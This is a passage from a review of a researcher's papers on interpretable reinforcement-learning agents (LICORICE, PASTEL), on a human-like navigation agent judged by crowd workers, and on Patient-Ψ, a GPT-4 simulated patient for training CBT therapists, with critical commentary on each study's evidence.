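where $N$ is the number of models and the sum counts how many of them predict the value $c$. In other words, the score is the share of models that disagree with the most popular answer. If three of the five predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the score is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$, the highest possible for five models and a yes-or-no concept. If all five agree, the score is 0 and a label would probably add little. For concepts that are continuous numbers, such as the angle of a pole, the algorithm uses the variance of the predictions.

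Ye and colleagues removed these components one at a time and found that each one's importance depended on the game. With a single round, the agent earned 53% of the maximum reward in PixelCartPole, where it balances a pole on a cart. Without decorrelation, it earned 78% in DoorKey, and without the disagreement score, it earned 58% in DynamicObstacles, a grid with moving balls. The full method earned at least 99% in all three games.

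The table below gives rewards as a percentage of what an agent earned when it had the true concepts. The "best simple method" is the best of three alternatives that use the same number of labels, such as labelling randomly chosen states.

| Game | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, CPM | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best simple method | Reward, LICORICE with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 36% | 6% |
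| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 89% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 96% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 98% | 13% |

LICORICE matched CPM's reward with a tiny fraction of the labels. In three of the games, simpler methods using the same number of labels earned almost as much reward, but in Boxing and Pong they predicted far more of the concepts incorrectly.

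Reward is a poor guide to whether the concepts are correct. With 1,000 labels in Pong, LICORICE earned 99% of the maximum reward while getting 65% of its concepts wrong. Even with 5,000 labels, it got 24% wrong. Many of these errors may be slight, since the researchers counted any value but the exact one as a mistake and some concepts have hundreds of possible values. Still, the agent's good play alone is no reason to trust its concept values for the ball.

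The last column comes from an attempt to replace human labellers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can read images. Its labels were usable in the two grid games but bad in the others. It struggled with speeds, which it had to infer from several frames, and even in DoorKey it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. Extra labels did not always help. In DynamicObstacles, the reward fell from 93% with 200 labels to 88% with 300. Newer models may well do better.

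The other results assume what Ye and colleagues call "perfect human annotation", but programs supplied all the labels. The programs took the concepts from the simulators' source code or, in the Atari games Boxing and Pong, from positions worked out from the game's memory. The experiments therefore show how few correct labels the algorithm needs, but they did not test how much work the labelling would be for people or what would happen when people made mistakes. A single label covers every concept in a state, so 300 labels in DoorKey mean 3,600 separate answers. Some answers would be very hard for anyone to give, such as the jerk of the paddle in Pong, which is the rate at which its acceleration changes.

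Ye and colleagues also tested whether correcting a concept improves the agent's decisions. They corrupted the concepts at random, which lowered the reward. The reward recovered when they restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most useful. In two DoorKey examples, correcting only whether the door was open was enough to change the agent's move. This is good evidence that the agent uses its concepts, and an explanation written afterwards could not provide it. But a program made the corrections using the true values, so the test doesn't show whether a person would notice a wrong concept in time.

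The researchers acknowledge that someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and that this choice can affect performance for reasons they do not fully understand. They also warn that people may trust an agent's bad decisions because it seems transparent. The paper does not include a user study, which could have measured that risk.

### Asking users which tree they prefer

Two trees can perform equally well but differ in how useful they are to the person in charge, for example if one is shorter and the other treats people more fairly. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang, Topin, Lirong Xia and Fang ask users about such differences during training. Their algorithm is called PASTEL, and Milani's 2024 CV lists an earlier version of the paper under that name.

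PASTEL describes each tree by a short list of features, such as performance or depth, and assumes a user gives each feature a weight. Suppose a bank wants a policy for approving loans and gives approvals a weight of 0.3 and fairness a weight of 0.8. Policy A scores 0.9 for approvals and 0.5 for fairness, so its value is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.67$. Policy B scores 0.6 and 0.8, for a value of 0.82.

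The algorithm doesn't know the weights and has to infer them from pairwise choices, much as TrueSkill infers skill from the BASALT judges' choices. It allows for inconsistent answers by assuming that the user prefers B to A with probability

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta(v_A - v_B))}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two values and $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the better one. With $\beta = 10$, this user would choose B about 82% of the time.

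Users will answer only so many questions, so PASTEL first removes every policy that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. A policy C with scores of 0.5 for approvals and 0.7 for fairness would be worse than B on both. Almost any user would choose B over C, so that choice would reveal nothing about how they trade approvals against fairness, whereas a choice between A and B would. Among the remaining policies, PASTEL looks for the pair where the user's choice is most uncertain, given its current estimates of the weights.

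After each answer, PASTEL updates its estimates and creates new trees to fit them by combining parts of existing trees and making random changes. It uses this evolutionary search because ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy piece by piece, while properties such as fairness or total size depend on the whole tree.

Milani and colleagues report that PASTEL's trees fitted users' preferences substantially better than trees from VIPER and another method, RDPS, in CartPole and PotholeWorld. PASTEL also needed fewer questions. But the researchers generated these preferences instead of collecting them from people. The method assumes that its list of features captures everything a user cares about in a policy, and synthetic preferences are a weak test of that assumption. A real user might reject a short, high-scoring tree because one of its rules looks wrong.

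## Studies of how people judge and use AI agents

Unlike the PASTEL experiments, two of Milani's other projects studied how real people respond to agents. In one, people watched characters run through a video game and judged which moved more like a human. In the other, therapists and students practised on a language model that played a patient. Both projects were about what people want from an agent besides competence at its task, though neither used readable policies.

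### Human-like movement in a video game

Game developers want computer-controlled characters to be believable, but training an agent only to reach a place quickly doesn't reward natural movement. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues built an agent that moves more naturally and studied how people judge it. The work came out of Milani's internship with Katja Hofmann at Microsoft Research, and Hofmann's colleague Sam Devlin was also a co-author.

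The study used a team combat game reduced to a single task. A character starts on an island, jumps to the main map and runs to a goal in one of 16 places. Devlin, Hofmann and others had trained two agents for this task in 2021. The "symbolic" agent received a simple numerical description of its situation, and the "hybrid" agent also received a small image. Both earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal, and lost reward for taking time or falling off the map.

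Milani and colleagues watched these agents and noticed that they turned suddenly or swung the camera about, ran into walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. They then trained a third agent, a version of the hybrid, whose reward function included a penalty for each fault (0.05 for hitting a wall, for example). Adding terms to a reward function to guide an agent's behaviour is called reward shaping. They also gave the third agent finer controls, with six turning angles on each side instead of three. All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds on average, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain how people judged them.

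The judges were Mechanical Turk workers. Each saw six pairs of videos, with a human player in one video and an agent in the other. They chose the one that "navigates more like a human would in the real world", explained why, and rated how certain they were. Each judge saw only one of the three agents.

| Agent | Judges | Median correct choices out of 6 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
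| Symbolic | 50 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 3 | 3 to 3 |

An agent passed if the interval included three, the score expected from guessing. Only the reward-shaping agent passed, and it still did when the researchers repeatedly reduced its group of judges to 50.

The interval of exactly three overstates the precision of the result, because a judge's score can take only seven values and the median can stay at three even if judges do slightly better than chance on average. Everyone who judged an agent also saw the same six pairs. If they reliably spotted the human in three pairs and picked the agent in the other three, the median would be three even though the videos were easy to tell apart. The study is good evidence that the changes made the agent more convincing, but weaker evidence that people cannot distinguish it from a human player. It also can't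 separate the effect of the penalties from that of the finer controls, because the researchers introduced them together.

The judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were about as confident about the reward-shaping agent as about the symbolic one, although they judged the symbolic agent far more accurately. The researchers suspect that short videos made people less sure about the symbolic agent, since its clips averaged 8.3 seconds, compared with 15.3 for the hybrid agent. Experience with video games made no detectable difference to accuracy, perhaps because everyone knows what walking and running look like.

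### What the judges looked for

Two researchers sorted 395 of the written explanations into categories they had developed from a 2022 paper by Evelyn Zuniga, Milani, Guy Leroy and others. Judges mentioned smoothness most often. It made up about 40% of the features they cited when they thought the movement was human, and about 49% when they thought it was not. Judges also often considered whether the character seemed to have a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings, for instance by collecting useful items. Some could cite only a feeling, or said that the character moved as they would.

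Judges who chose correctly more than 80% of the time were more likely to describe smooth movement as human. Less accurate judges more often treated it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected AI to move perfectly. Milani and colleagues suggest that people's judgements depend on what they believe AI can do. This is plausible, but the difference may also partly reflect which agent people saw. The accurate group probably included a disproportionate number of people who had watched the hybrid agent, whose sudden turns made smoothness a reliable clue that the other player was human.

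The judges also understood the question in different ways. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how a player controls a character, two were clearly about how people move in real life, and the rest were unclear. One judge thought bumping into a wall looked human, because players get distracted. Another ruled out a character because its jump would have badly hurt a real person, although a human player might make the same jump.

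A more human-like agent is not necessarily a better one. All three agents reached the goal about equally fast, and an agent might seem more human by making mistakes that nobody wants. Human-likeness is useful for purposes such as making a game character believable or testing a game as a typical player would. However, the judges only watched short clips and did not play alongside the agents, and the study did not measure whether the more human-like agent made the game more enjoyable.

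The result also qualifies Milani's argument for learning from human feedback, because a few hand-written penalties were enough here. Collisions and sharp turns are easy to measure once somebody has noticed them. The researchers expect this approach to be harder for more complex behaviour, such as BASALT's house-building task, and suggest training agents on players' demonstrations and preferences there.

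### Patient-Ψ: a simulated patient for trainee therapists

In *Patient-Ψ* (2024), Ruiyi Wang, Milani and colleagues used GPT-4 to play patients in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a common treatment that helps people recognise and change unhelpful thought patterns. Wang and Milani were joint first authors, and both worked on the user study. Wang also worked on the model, interface and data, and Milani worked on the interviews that preceded the study. Zhiyu Zoey Chen led the project, Hong Shen and Fei Fang advised it, and the co-authors included specialists in psychology, psychiatry and social work.

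The team first interviewed seven experts and five trainees. All seven experts said their training had not prepared them for real patients. Role-play with classmates was too tidy, while real patients might argue, ramble, say very little or tell the therapist what they thought the therapist wanted to hear. The team used these descriptions to design the simulated patients. Patient-Ψ is presumably the mental health example of human-centred design in NYU Courant's notice for Milani's 2026 talk, although it involved no reinforcement learning, only written instructions to GPT-4.

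A CBT therapist tries to work out a patient's cognitive model, a diagram of how the patient's beliefs lead to distress in particular situations. Suppose an office worker panics whenever her manager asks to see her. The eight parts of her model might be:

- **Relevant history:** her parents criticised every poor mark at school.
- **Core belief:** "I am incompetent."
- **Intermediate belief:** "If I make one mistake, everyone will see that I can't do this job."
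- **Coping strategy:** she checks her work repeatedly and never asks for help.
- **Situation:** her manager asks for a meeting.
- **Automatic thought:** "I'm about to be fired."
- **Emotion:** anxiety.
- **Behaviour:** she calls in sick.

She would probably mention the meeting and the sick day readily, but she may never have put the core belief into words, so the therapist has to infer it from what she says.

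Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these models, inspired by GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of therapy transcripts and their own experience. Ninety-four include a belief about being helpless, 71 about being unlovable and 15 about being worthless. None includes "I don't deserve to live", one of the 19 specific core beliefs in the CBT textbook the team followed, so trainees can't use these patients to practise recognising it.

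A training session has four steps:

1. The trainee chooses a conversational style: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, easily sidetracked or too eager to please. The system randomly selects a cognitive model that suits the style and displays the patient's history.
2. The trainee interviews the patient by text. GPT-4 has the full model, but its instructions are to let the model shape its answers without revealing the diagram, and to bring up deeper concerns gradually.
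3. The trainee fills in their own version of the model.
4. The system shows the original beside it, and the trainee can go back to the conversation to refine their answers.

Because the simulated patient was built from a known model, trainees can check their answers against that model without a supervisor. This check is useful only if the patient's conversation reflects the model.

### What therapists and students thought of it

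Twenty mental health practitioners and 13 social work students tested the system. Each had two sessions with it and two with a simpler version of GPT-4, in random order. The simpler version had only a general description of a patient with depression or anxiety, with no choice of styles or answer key. Participants also compared both tools with traditional training, such as textbooks and role-play with classmates. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2, where a positive number favours the first tool named.

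| Comparison | Realism, practitioners | Training value, practitioners | Training value, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ vs simple GPT-4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Patient-Ψ vs traditional training | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Simple GPT-4 vs traditional training | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Both groups clearly preferred Patient-Ψ. But they also rated the simple GPT-4 version well above traditional training, so much of the appeal may come from having any patient to practise on. The study can't show how much of Patient-Ψ's advantage over the simple version came from the cognitive models, the styles or the answer key. All the practitioners wanted the answer key and the choice of styles. They found the simple version too forthcoming, and one compared it to "doing therapy with a therapist".

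The practitioners rated 97% of the simulated patients as at least moderately accurate reflections of their cognitive models. Their own attempts to identify the core beliefs matched the answer key less closely, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.77 for the three broad kinds of belief and 0.44 for the 19 specific ones. Some of the specific beliefs overlap, such as "I am helpless" and "I am powerless, weak, vulnerable", and scores across so many categories are noisy. Still, a student whose answer differs from the key may have made a reasonable interpretation, and people more easily agree that a model fits a conversation after they have read the model.

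Making a simulated patient's thoughts easier to identify can make the patient less realistic. One practitioner wanted the patients to use more emotion words, since trainees couldn't see their faces or hear their voices. Another, who had worked with people from prisons, said that such patients tend not to use emotion words at all.

Wang and colleagues also tried using two language models as evaluators in place of the practitioners. On a five-point scale for realism, practitioners gave Patient-Ψ 4.10, GPT-4 gave it 3.53 and Llama 3 gave it 3.06. GPT-4 gave its highest scores to the simple version of itself, which the practitioners found less realistic. Yet it was good at working out the patients' cognitive models. For instance, it picked the right situation from five options 97% of the time. It evidently had extensive knowledge of CBT, but its ratings were a poor guide to how patients talk.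 GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and newer models may rate realism more accurately.

Students felt that Patient-Ψ improved their abilities and confidence more than the alternatives did, but the study did not test whether they had become better at formulating cognitive models or treating patients. Greater confidence is weak evidence of improvement, and the navigation judges' confidence had been a poor guide to their accuracy. The sample was small, and the team recruited it through its clinical members' professional networks and participants' referrals.

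The researchers acknowledge that they measured only perceptions and propose long-term randomised trials. A trial could use the answer key as a simple measure of whether students' diagrams become more accurate with practice. The trial would also need to test students with real patients, since they might only get better at interpreting GPT-4's responses.

Other researchers have continued to work on simulated patients. *PatientHub* (2026) presents a common framework for them, *Beyond Prompt* (2026) concerns patients with cognitive impairments, and *PsyInterviewee* (2026) concerns mental health interviews. All three cite Patient-Ψ, which suggests that it has been influential but doesn't show that it makes better therapists.

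### Creators' use of AI and recent work

Milani also co-wrote a study on how creators use generative AI tools responsibly. Jini Kim was the first of its eight authors, who also included Shen and Jodi Forlizzi. Milani listed it as under review in her October 2024 CV.

There are no confirmed papers by Milani on new subjects since mid-2025, including any from her work with Ranganath and Chopra at NYU.
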